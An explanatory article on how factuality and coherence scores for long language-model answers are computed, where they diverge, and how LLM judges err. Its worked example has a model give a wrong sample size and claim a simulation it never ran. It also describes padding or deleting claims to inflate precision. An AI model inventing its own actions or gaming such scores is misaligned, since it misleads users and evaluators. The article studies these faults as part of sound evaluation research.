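# Factuality and coherence scores for long technical answers from language models, and why they diverge

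## What do factuality and coherence scores measure?

Language models often answer technical questions in several paragraphs that name a method, work through the numbers and end in a recommendation. Researchers and developers commonly give each of these answers two scores, and an answer can do well on one and badly on the other. A factuality score measures how far the answer's claims are true. A coherence score rates how well the parts of the text are ordered and connected, and how consistent they are with each other.

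Language models now do much of the grading. These LLM judges rate or compare other models' answers. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a judge receives the item to grade, a criterion such as fluency or accuracy, an instruction to grade items individually or against each other, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a label or a ranking, perhaps with an explanation. In *Harness Annealing* (2026), for example, GPT-5.5 grades answers to software questions against a reference answer. It gives separate marks from 1 to 20 for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. Correctness means agreement with the reference, while ambiguity and poor organisation lower the clarity mark. The total is the sum of the five marks, so four extra marks for clarity offset four lost on correctness.

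### A sample-size question

Suppose the manager of an online shop knows that 10% of visitors buy something, and she hopes a new page will raise that to 12%. She asks a language model how many visitors must see each version for a test to detect that rise. She wants a two-sided test at the 5% level, so if the new page changes nothing, the test should have only a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a difference in either direction. She also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size.

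The model's answer is well written. It names the test, then gives a formula for n, the number of users per group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two conversion rates, and z₁ and z₂ are constants set by the chosen error level and power. Each term p(1 − p) is a variance, which measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies from user to user. The answer fills in the values, gives a sample size, mentions a simulation that confirms it, and ends with practical advice. It contains twelve claims in total.

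| Claim | Kind | True? |
|---|---|---|
| A two-proportion z-test is the right test | Looked-up fact | Yes |
| The formula above gives the sample size | Looked-up fact | Yes |
| z₁ = 1.96 | Looked-up fact | Yes |
| z₂ = 0.84 | Looked-up fact | Yes |
| The variance at 10% is 0.09 | Derived quantity | Yes |
| The variance at 12% is 0.1056 | Derived quantity | Yes |
| The squared difference is 0.0004 | Derived quantity | Yes |
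| Smaller effects need larger samples | Looked-up fact | Yes |
| Peeking at the results early raises the rate of false positives | Looked-up fact | Yes |
| The variance is largest near 50% | Looked-up fact | Yes |
| The test needs about 1,900 users per group | Derived quantity | No |
| A simulation of 10,000 runs gave 80.2% power | Process claim | No |

Two sources support the textbook material. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and the same test, and the table of constants in *Statistical primer* has 1.960 and 0.842. In an example from Naqvi and colleagues, a study needs only 167 people per group to tell 50% from 65%, which supports the claim about small effects.

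The answer's own formula and inputs give a sample size about twice the one it recommends. The constants add up to 2.8, which squared is 7.84. Multiplying by the summed variances, 0.1956, gives 1.5335, and dividing that by 0.0004 gives 3,834, or 3,839 with unrounded constants. *Statistical primer* has a slightly different formula, which uses the average of the two rates in one of its terms and gives 3,841. The correct figure is therefore about 3,840 per group. With the recommended 1,900 users per group, the test would have a power of roughly 50%, so the manager would miss a real improvement about half the time.

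The model never ran a simulation. If it had run one with 1,900 users per group, the result would have been close to 50%, far from 80.2%.

The middle column labels each claim by kind because each kind needs a different check. A reader can confirm a looked-up fact in a reference work. A derived quantity is a number calculated from inputs, so a search engine is of little use for checking it, and testing "1,900" means redoing the calculation. A process claim is a statement about what the model did. Only a record of the model's actions can show whether it ran a simulation, for example, and graders often work without one. The judge in *Harness Annealing* is given the question, the reference answer and the final answer, but not the history of what the system did or what its tools returned.

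### True according to what?

Each row of the table is an atomic claim, a short statement taken from an answer that carries one piece of information and can be true or false on its own. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) did much to popularize the idea in *FActScore*, where they had language models write short biographies and checked each claim. They chose a unit smaller than the sentence because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on any of those sentences would have been wrong about part of it.

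Factual precision is the share of an answer's checked claims that have support. The sample-size answer scores ten out of twelve, or 83%, even though its one essential number is wrong by a factor of two. The score is this high because every claim counts equally, an assumption that Min and colleagues state openly, so the value 0.0004 counts as much as the figure the manager will act on. Precision also ignores what an answer leaves out. Omissions instead lower factual recall, which is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that actually appear in the answer. Min and colleagues measured only precision, and they point out that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts.

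Even the count of twelve claims depends partly on how one divides the answer. *Molecular Facts* (2024) notes that researchers rarely define an atomic fact rigorously, and cites a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. If one split the sentence about the simulation into three claims (a simulation took place, it had 10,000 runs, it gave 80.2%), the same answer would have ten true claims out of fourteen, and its precision would drop to 71%.

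Min and colleagues check whether a claim is supported by a particular source that users trust, rather than whether it is true absolutely. For biographies, they chose Wikipedia. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of source. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call this an error because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering would call it correct.

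Liu and colleagues conclude that measuring factuality requires specifying a reference that fixes what is true, which part of it is relevant to the question, and a rule for handling conflicts between sources. Each claim is then true, false or unknown relative to that reference. For example, the model's invented claim that it ran 10,000 simulations is unknown if the reference is a statistics textbook, but false if the reference is a log of the model's actions.

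In practice researchers have settled on two main versions of factuality, truth about the world and agreement with a supplied source. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, test agreement with a source. They give the model a document and a request, and they count a response as accurate only if every claim that needs support has it in the prompt. The model may not bring in outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. Now imagine that the shop's manager had attached an in-house guide which recommends 1,900 users per group and gives no reasons. Under this rule the wrong figure would pass and 3,840 would fail. (Jacovi and colleagues kept questions that need mathematics out of their benchmark, so the case would not arise there, but documents with wrong numbers in them are hardly rare elsewhere.)

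The two versions of factuality also rank models differently. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measured both on the models of late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on questions it had to answer from memory, compared with 63.2% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. On agreement with a supplied document, the older model scored higher, at 74.2% compared with 69.0%. A factuality score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version it measures.

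### What a reader can see in the text alone

Coherence has an older literature in linguistics. Two 2023 papers, *CoheSentia* and *A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment*, use the linguist Tanya Reinhart's 1980 definition, which sets three conditions for a coherent text. Formal links such as pronouns and connectives must join its sentences (cohesion). Each sentence must be logically compatible with those before it (consistency). The sentences must also relate to the topic and the situation (relevance).

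People who evaluate language models tend to use a looser definition. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked human raters to score news summaries. They defined coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences", meaning that a summary should build from sentence to sentence and not be a heap of related information. They separately scored fluency, which is how grammatical and easy to read the individual sentences are. They also scored consistency, but they used the word for agreement with the source article, which is a form of factuality, whereas Reinhart used it for agreement among the sentences themselves.

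Careful raters can tell these qualities apart. One summary in the collection repeats words ("camera camera camera") but gets its facts right, and the experts gave it 5.0 out of 5 for agreement with the source and 1.7 for fluency. Another reads smoothly but confuses who slipped on a manhole cover, and they gave it 4.7 for fluency, 2.7 for coherence and 2.0 for agreement with the source.

The basic difference between the two scores is the evidence a judge needs. A judge can rate coherence from the question and the answer alone, but rating factuality also requires something to check the answer against, such as a reference work, a supplied document, a calculation or a log.

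The wrong sample size blurs this distinction a little. The answer states every input and then a result that does not follow from them, so by Reinhart's consistency condition it contradicts itself, and a reader could discover this without consulting other sources. But only someone who does the multiplication would notice, and a rater who reads for order and flow has no particular reason to do it. The invented simulation even makes the text read better, because its 80.2% is close to the 80% that the manager asked for and gives the paragraph on sample size a satisfying end. A rater could reasonably give this answer full marks for coherence.

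### From one score to several

Early research on long answers relied heavily on a single automatic score. In *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) built the first large dataset for the task from about 270,000 threads on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They wrote that a good answer should be accurate, fluent and coherent, but they measured accuracy mainly with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. They also used human raters. When they tried letting crowdworkers answer "I don't know" to whether an answer was correct, the workers chose that option only about 8% of the time.

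*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) showed that ROUGE is a poor measure of the quality of long answers. Repeating the question five times scored 16.9, and a reply to a random, unrelated question scored 15.5, while RAG, a real question-answering system of the time, scored 14.1. The paper's own system, which had topped the public ELI5 leaderboard, outscored the longest human-written answers by 24.4 to 21.2, but human judges preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. ROUGE measures word overlap, which is unreliable here because good answers to an open-ended question may share few words, and a bad answer can use many of the same words as a good one.

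The annotators' limited knowledge also weakened the human judgements. Most of the annotators in that study were graduate students in computer science, but the questions covered history, politics and biology. In interviews they said that they often did not know the technical topics and found it hard to assess whether an answer was correct, even with access to Wikipedia. The crowdworkers who seldom chose "I don't know" may have had the same difficulty.

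One remedy was to give raters evidence. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model to browse the web and quote passages to support its answers, so that raters could judge accuracy without doing their own research. The raters assessed factual accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, instead recruited experts in seven fields and compared their reasons for preferring an answer with those of WebGPT's non-expert raters. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 of 50 justifications, and the non-experts in 20 of 50. The experts still disagreed about which answer was better overall because they valued different qualities, and none of twelve automatic metrics reliably matched their preferences. Xu and colleagues urged researchers to rate qualities such as factuality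 and completeness separately instead of using a single overall score.

Current practice largely follows that advice. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) scores long answers on nine separate qualities. It measures coherence by prompting a language model to rate the text, and factuality by using a tool that checks the answer's verifiable claims.

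## How is the factuality of a long answer turned into a number?

Most factuality scores for long answers come from a procedure called decompose-then-verify. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and discards any that can't be checked. The system then gathers evidence, usually from Wikipedia or a web search, and a language model labels each claim as supported or unsupported. Finally, a formula turns the labels into a score. Researchers have revised every step since 2023, often to fix faults in earlier versions.

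### Making the list of claims

Suppose the sample-size answer contains this sentence: "With z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 the formula gives about 1,900 users per group, and a simulation of 10,000 runs gave 80.2% power." It splits into four claims, one for each constant, one for the sample size and one for the simulation. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) uses a language model to split an answer into claims, one sentence at a time.

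A model that extracts claims from one sentence at a time can produce claims that can't be understood on their own. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", which FActScore extracted from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. Nobody can check that claim without knowing who "he" is. An intermediate method, SAFE, added a step in which a model rewrites vague references. (Wei and colleagues published SAFE in 2024 together with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics.) VeriScore avoids the extra step by giving the extraction model more text: the question, up to three sentences before the current one, and one sentence after it.

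Missing conditions were a bigger problem than unclear pronouns in *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted. About 13% of the claims were incomplete. Of these, 51% had lost a condition and 38% had ambiguous wording. One original answer stated that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE's claim included the drop without the condition.

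The sample-size answer can have the same fault. "The test needs about 1,900 users per group" is false for a rise from 10% to 12% but about right for a rise from 10% to 12.9%. A checker given the claim without the two rates cannot tell whether it is true.

The annotators also looked for relations that the list had lost, such as one event causing or preceding another, and found an average of 1.24 per answer. Lost relations matter because an answer can state two true facts and wrongly assert that one explains the other. VeriFact has three language models check for incomplete claims and lost relations. If any of them flags a problem, a model rewrites the claim or adds a new one that states the relation.

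Completing a claim often changes the verdict on it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues checked a set of incomplete claims before and after repairing them by hand, and 24.9% of the repaired claims received a different label. Far fewer claims were labelled as supported, and more were labelled as contradicted. Incomplete claims were frequent in the answers they used, so the effect on ordinary answers is probably smaller. The result still suggests that the older methods made models look more factual than they were.

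Some sentences contain nothing to check, but FActScore and SAFE extract claims from them anyway. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". If the checker finds no evidence for claims like these, an opinion or anecdote lowers the answer's score. VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with all the modifiers needed to identify it in the real world. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. It found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories, and human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

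This filter can also raise a bad answer's score. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster successor to VeriScore, adds that a verifiable claim should be checkable against reliable external sources such as Wikipedia. A splitter that applied this rule strictly would drop the invented claim about the simulation, leaving ten true claims out of eleven, so the invention would not lower the score.

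Researchers still don't agree on how large a claim should be. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, compared several splitters. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.92 claims per text, another trained method produced 1.66, and their own splitter produced 8.14. They treat the right size as whatever the checker handles best, and train their splitter partly on whether a separate checker reaches the correct verdict on its claims. Their splitter also works in a different order. It first decides whether a sentence contains anything checkable, then makes the sentence self-contained, notes relations such as cause and comparison, and splits it last so that those relations survive.

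### Gathering evidence and labelling claims

FActScore's automatic checker retrieves passages from Wikipedia, places them before the claim and prompts a language model with "True or False?". This works for people who have a Wikipedia page. For other topics, SAFE searches Google, and checking a single claim can take five searches and eight calls to a language model. VeriScore simplifies the search by using the claim itself as the query and up to ten results as evidence. VeriFact generates several queries for each claim, downloads the pages and selects the five most relevant passages.

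Whether a claim counts as supported depends on how much of it the evidence must cover. VeriScore requires support for every part. It treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim with three parts, so if the year were wrong, the whole claim would fail. FActScore would probably split the same sentence into several claims and fail only one of them, so the same mistake would lower the score less.

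A claim can also be "unsupported" either because evidence contradicts it or because the search found too little to decide. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using search results, and 55% were supported, 3% were contradicted and 42% were inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive cases. Most claims that count against an answer are therefore inconclusive, and some of those are true. If a search found no evidence for any of the three correct derived quantities in the sample-size answer, for example, the answer would have seven supported claims out of twelve, or 58%.

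Sources can also disagree with each other, and a checker that reads them in a single prompt has no explicit rule for weighing them. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker called FactReasoner, which assigns each claim a 50% starting probability of being true and each passage from a reliable source a higher one, such as 99%. A model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each claim and the other passages. FactReasoner then calculates each claim's probability from all these values together and labels the claim true if the result is above 50%.

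In the older methods, a fixed program sends every claim through the same steps. In *EAVer*, the newest of the main methods, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single small language model to run the whole process as an agent that chooses its own next action. The model lists the claims, groups those about the same subject and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it labels them all without searching. Otherwise it runs one search for the group, writes a short memo of what it found, and uses the memo for all the related claims.

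EAVer needs far fewer searches than older methods because claims about one subject tend to need the same pages. It averaged 3.14 searches per answer, compared with 15.62 for VeriFastScore, the older method that used the fewest. It also agreed with human labels better than the other search-based methods did. The risk is that the agent is confident but wrong about a claim, and so never searches for evidence. Zheng and colleagues found that 85.1% of its verdicts on high-confidence claims were correct, so about 15% were wrong.

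| Method | Main change | Evidence | Searches per answer in Zheng and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | Scores atomic claims | Wikipedia in the original | 35.9 |
| SAFE (2024) | Rewrites vague claims | Google, up to five searches per claim | 106.9 |
| VeriScore (2024) | Keeps only verifiable claims | Google, one search per claim | 19.2 |
| VeriFact (2025) | Restores lost conditions and relations | Google, several queries per claim | Not tested |
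| EAVer (2026) | Searches only when unsure | Google, shared by related claims | 3.1 |

### From labels to a score

With S supported claims and N unsupported ones, factual precision is:

P = S / (S + N)

A model's FActScore is the average of this number over the prompts it answers. In Min and colleagues' test, ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies. Answering only the easy prompts or making fewer claims can raise the score, so they recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims beside it.

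Wei and colleagues tried to build this correction into the score itself. They chose a number K, the count of supported claims at which an answer earns full marks for recall:

R_K = min(S / K, 1)

They then combined precision and recall:

F1@K = 2PR_K / (P + R_K)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is zero if no claim has support. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so an answer with very poor recall scores low even if its precision is perfect.

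The sample-size answer has a precision of 10/12, or 0.83. If K is 10, the answer has enough supported claims for full recall, and F1@10 = (2 × 0.83 × 1) / (0.83 + 1) = 0.91. The two false claims lower F1@10 by 0.09, compared with 0.17 for precision alone.

The result also depends heavily on K. If K were 20, recall would be 0.5 and the same answer would score 0.625. The LongFact study based K on the answer lengths that people prefer. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 in that study with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178.

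Song and colleagues instead set K to the median number of claims in all the models' answers to a given type of prompt. An answer's score then depends on how many claims the other models make. If they made more, the score of the sample-size answer could drop from 0.91 to 0.625 even though its text stayed the same. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) follows this approach, using VeriScore as its main measure and GPT-5 as the checker, but it takes the median of supported claims only.

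### What happens when every claim counts the same

If the model had left out both the sample size and the simulation, ten claims would remain, all of them true. Precision and F1@10 would both be 1.00, even though the question would go unanswered. An answer with the correct figure of 3,840 and no invented simulation would also score 1.00. An answer that gave the right sample size but made two errors in its closing advice could score 0.83, the same as the answer that misleads the manager.

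This matters more once people use the score to improve answers. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' system checks an answer, passes the faulty claims to a language model for rewriting, and repeats until precision reaches a chosen threshold or stops rising. The rewriting model corrects false claims where it can and omits claims it could not verify. This often improves the answer for a reader, but deleting "about 1,900 users per group" would raise precision just as much as correcting it.

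A model can raise its score by adding material as well as by removing it. If it padded its answer with ten remarks such as "a conversion rate is a percentage" and "visitors can leave a website", precision would rise from 10/12 to 20/22, or 0.91. F1@20 would rise even more, from 0.625 to 0.95. Wei and colleagues introduced its recall term, R_K, to penalise thin answers, but R_K counts supported claims whether or not they are useful, so padding raises it too.

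Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined this weakness in *CORE*. They point out that a biography of Joe Biden could earn perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, and they found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text easily exceed 80%. An honest answer can get some of the same benefit by accident if the splitter produces overlapping or obvious claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place."

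CORE is a filter that sits between splitting and checking. It removes claims that repeat or follow from one another, and it prefers informative claims to obvious ones. To measure how informative a claim c is, Jiang and colleagues first write a list H of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". The weight of the claim is then:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

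A claim that is 99% likely given the list has a weight of about 0.01, while one that is 5% likely has a weight of about 3. The filter selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another.

A filter like this should remove most of the ten empty remarks from the padded sample-size answer and bring precision back to about 0.83. Precision would not fall below that, because the filter selects which claims count without using information about what the user needed. The figure of 1,900 would still count as one claim among twelve.

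Improving the measure further requires weighting claims by how much they matter to the question. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) cites a 2025 method by Wanner and colleagues that includes each claim's relevance and importance when calculating precision. If the claim of 1,900 counted as much as the other eleven claims together, the precision of the sample-size answer would be 10/22, or 0.45. Someone has to choose that weight, and a different choice would change the score.

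### Why completeness is harder to measure

To calculate precision, a checker needs only the answer and some evidence. Recall also requires a list of what the answer should have contained, and for most questions nobody has written one. Precision alone can hide large differences in how much information answers contain. In Min and colleagues' test, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's contained 37. Counting facts also doesn't show how important a missing one is. One biography of Mary I of England in their paper is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

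K is a crude substitute for the missing list. Jafari and colleagues call it brittle because the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and the level of detail the user wants, and one cannot infer that number from what models happen to write. A fixed K sets the same target number of facts for simple and complicated questions.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues built FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 questions, each with a list of reference facts. Recall is the share of those facts that an answer contains. For 447 questions from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, the facts come from popular human-written answers. For the other 649, which come from real conversations with chatbots, the facts are claims from four language models' answers that passed VeriFact's check.

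One of their cases shows what the lists add. A user asks why English is not the official language of the United States. The model replies that the country has no official language at the federal level, which was correct at the time, but it gives no reason. The answer's precision is 100% and its recall is 34%.

Recall against these lists, however, seems to measure partly how closely an answer resembles the reference the graders used. GPT-4o's recall was 77% on questions with model-written references and 17% on those with human-written ones, while its precision was similar on both (85% and 81%). GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied the model-written references, which inflates the 77% figure, but models that supplied none showed a similar gap. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater diversity of human answers.

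Jafari and colleagues take their reference facts from retrieved documents and weight them by importance. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. The method rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combines them into an importance score. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts.

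A list for the sample-size question might contain five facts. The correct figure of 3,840 has an importance of 1, the choice of test and the formula have 0.75 each, and two pieces of practical advice have 0.25 each. If the model's answer covers everything except the figure, its plain recall is 4/5, or 0.80, and its weighted recall is 2/3, or 0.67. But the weighting helps only if 3,840 is on the list. Retrieved documents probably wouldn't contain it, so someone would have to calculate it first.

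Some questions have no definite list. FactRBench excludes requests such as "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?" because too many different answers would be acceptable. This is practical for a benchmark, but people often ask such questions.

### Scoring completeness with two-level rubrics

In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) present GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta with 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, on subjects such as food, plants and vehicles. It also has a text-only version. They argue that a flat list of required facts misdescribes most good answers. For example, a good answer to a question about which dishes use an ingredient names several, but no particular dish is required. If the question is how an object reached its modern form, the steps have to come in the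 right order.

An LLM judge, on the other hand, is most consistent when it answers simple yes-or-no questions. GAMUT therefore describes each good answer twice. The first description, the meta-rubric, records its structure using five types of item:

- a single fact
- a strict list, in which every entry is required
- a flexible list, from which an answer must cover enough entries
- a process, whose steps have an order
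- a relationship between things

Each item also has a level of importance. A correct answer must contain the Answer-Critical content, Valuable content improves the answer, and Context is helpful background.

Fixed rules then convert the meta-rubric into a plain checklist. For example, suppose an Answer-Critical item is a flexible list of seven dishes, of which an answer must name at least two. It becomes one Answer-Critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven Valuable checks, one per dish. Naming two dishes satisfies the requirement, and naming more earns extra credit. A process becomes one check for each step and another for the order. The average question has about 15 checks, and 98% of the questions have some structure that a list of separate facts could not express.

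Gemini 3.1 Pro researched and drafted the rubrics, and a small team of trained annotators revised them. The same model is the main judge and has the highest score, 58.7%. Chen and colleagues tested for favouritism by re-grading every answer with Claude Opus 4.8, which produced the same ranking. This is good evidence that the grading is fair, but weaker evidence about whether the rubrics favour facts that Gemini tends to mention, since both judges used the same rubrics.

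The judge gives one of four verdicts on each check: the answer meets it, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. With M, H, O and C as the numbers of these verdicts, the score for each level of importance is:

s = (M + 0.5H − 2C) / (M + H + O + 2C)

A contradiction therefore lowers the score more than an omission does. The final score weights the Answer-Critical level at 0.6, Valuable at 0.3 and Context at 0.1, so many correct background facts cannot outweigh a failure on the main point.

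Suppose a rubric for the sample-size question has three Answer-Critical checks: the correct figure, the right test and the formula. The model's answer meets two and contradicts one, so its score at that level is (2 − 2) / (2 + 2) = 0. If it meets every check at the other two levels, its final score is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40. The table compares this score with the two alternatives from earlier.

| Answer | Precision | F1@10 | Score by GAMUT's formula |
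|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure, invented simulation | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| No figure, no simulation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Correct figure, no simulation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the last column puts the three answers in the order the manager would. Padding would not change its scores either, because empty remarks match no check. But a rubric contains only what its writers expected in a good answer, so it does not penalise false statements on any other subject. No check in this rubric mentions a simulation, so the invented simulation does not lower the score, and the whole 0.60 loss comes from the wrong figure.

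## How far can a factuality score be trusted, and what do current models score?

Every factuality score combines individual verdicts, which in most systems come from an LLM judge. If the judge often rejects true claims or accepts false ones, the score will be unreliable however the verdicts are combined. Researchers test judges by measuring how often they agree with human labels on claims and answers. Agreement depends heavily on what information the judge is given.

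### The same judge with and without evidence

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran the same judges twice on the same answers. The blind judge saw the answer and, in some tests, the question. The informed judge, the same model with the same instructions, also saw the material the answer had to respect, such as passages returned by a search.

In one of their cases, the question was how much people typically pay to build another storey onto a home. A search returned three passages, and the system replied that it could not work out the cost from them, although the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $400 to $500. The blind judge checked this reply three times and found nothing wrong with it. The reply was fluent and cautious, and declining to guess would have been right if the passages had lacked the information.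 When the judge could read the passages, it flagged the reply.

Kumar and colleagues compared judges with and without access to a source document on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by the document. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge rejects and the share of supported claims that it accepts. Guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

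A stronger judge did not make up for the missing document. The three judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the most expensive costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest. The best judge without the document still did much worse than the worst judge with it. A second test, in which judges had to quote the faulty text in an answer, gave the same result. In that test, judges without the document also flagged 73–80% of the text in error-free answers, compared with 25–57% for judges with it.

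Error rates like these distort a factuality score in a way that one can calculate. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of the supported claims and wrongly accepts a share b of the unsupported ones. An answer whose true precision is P will then receive, on average, a score of:

measured precision = aP + b(1 − P)

Of the supported claims among the 1,100, the judge wrongly rejected 43% without the document and 15% with it. Combining these rates with the lowest balanced accuracy in each group gives a = 0.57 and b = 0.44 for a blind judge, and a = 0.85 and b = 0.30 for an informed one.

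| True precision | Average score from the blind judge | Average score from the informed judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 30% |
| 50% | 51% | 58% |
| 83% (the sample-size answer) | 55% | 76% |
| 100% | 57% | 85% |

The blind judge's score is nearly useless, because an entirely false answer and an entirely true one end up only 13 points apart. The informed judge can rank answers if they contain enough claims, but it shrinks a real difference of ten points to about five and a half, and it gives a perfect answer 85%. (The calculation assumes that the judge is equally reliable on every claim, which is too generous, as a later experiment shows.)

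Kumar and colleagues added a detector to a blind judge to look for contradictions inside the answer. It cut false alarms by about two-thirds, but the share of errors found also fell from 65% to 30%, because the errors contradicted the source rather than other parts of the answer. Such a detector would also miss the invented simulation in the sample-size answer, because its 80.2% figure is consistent with the rest of the text.

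Evidence helped more on some datasets than on others. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on a set of dialogues, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, where the judge apparently had difficulty using so much text. The measured gain can also depend on the scoring method. When judges described errors in their own words, one method of matching their descriptions to the marked errors showed a large increase in errors found, and a stricter method showed none. The balanced accuracies above avoid this problem because they come directly from human labels.

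The three researchers work at a company, Hosho, and derived many of their predictions from a theory of control systems. They wrote down 83 specific predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction but only 32 reached the size they had set, and most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. They report these failures in full. The difference between blind and informed judges held across several datasets and all three judges, so it is much better supported than the theory.

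### When the evidence misleads the judge

An informed judge needs the right source. Kumar and colleagues replaced the true source with one of the same type and length that belonged to a different question. The judge raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the true source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with the wrong one. It did catch more of the real errors with the wrong source than with none, but probably only because it flagged more of everything.

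A correct reference answer can also mislead a judge. On news summaries, a judge that could read the original article wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When the researchers also gave it a good summary written by a person, that figure rose to 70%. They attribute the rise to a reference summary being only one of many acceptable ones, so a true sentence it omits looks unsupported even though the article supports it. A reference helped on questions with a single correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.645 with neither.

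In the sample-size question, a reference answer that gives 3,840 would help a judge reject 1,900. But if the reference didn't mention peeking at the results early, the judge might also reject the model's true claim about peeking.

Incomplete evidence causes a different problem. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a document which a newer one has replaced, using 48 such replacements among internet technical standards. The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and in some runs also a line from a record of which documents were still in force.

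With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated documents as still in force.

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record | Caught with the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
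| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it, although it could still read both documents. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped the judges catch few of the errors they had missed because of the record. The warning helped three judges catch most of them, but it also brought back false alarms about older documents that a newer one had only updated. The test covers one narrow kind of error, but gaps like these are common in real records, and an ordinary factuality score doesn't show when a judge has relied on a record with such a gap.

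Shah and colleagues counted an outdated citation as caught only if the judge said that a newer document had replaced the cited one. Judges given both texts but no record almost never flagged an outdated citation for any other reason.

However, judges with both texts made many irrelevant complaints about correct answers. Of the 48 answers that cited the current document, Claude objected to 19 (40%) and Gemini to 22 (46%), but neither ever said that the document was out of date. A scorer who counted every objection as a detected error would have marked those correct answers as faulty. The researchers suspect that the wording of the questions provoked the complaints.

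Most factuality scores record only the label, so a verdict that is right for the wrong reason gets full credit. Suppose a judge rejects the incorrect figure "about 1,900 users per group" on the mistaken grounds that a z-test is unsuitable. The label would be correct, but anyone who followed the judge's advice would replace a suitable test and might leave the wrong number in place.

### Claims that matter most are harder to check

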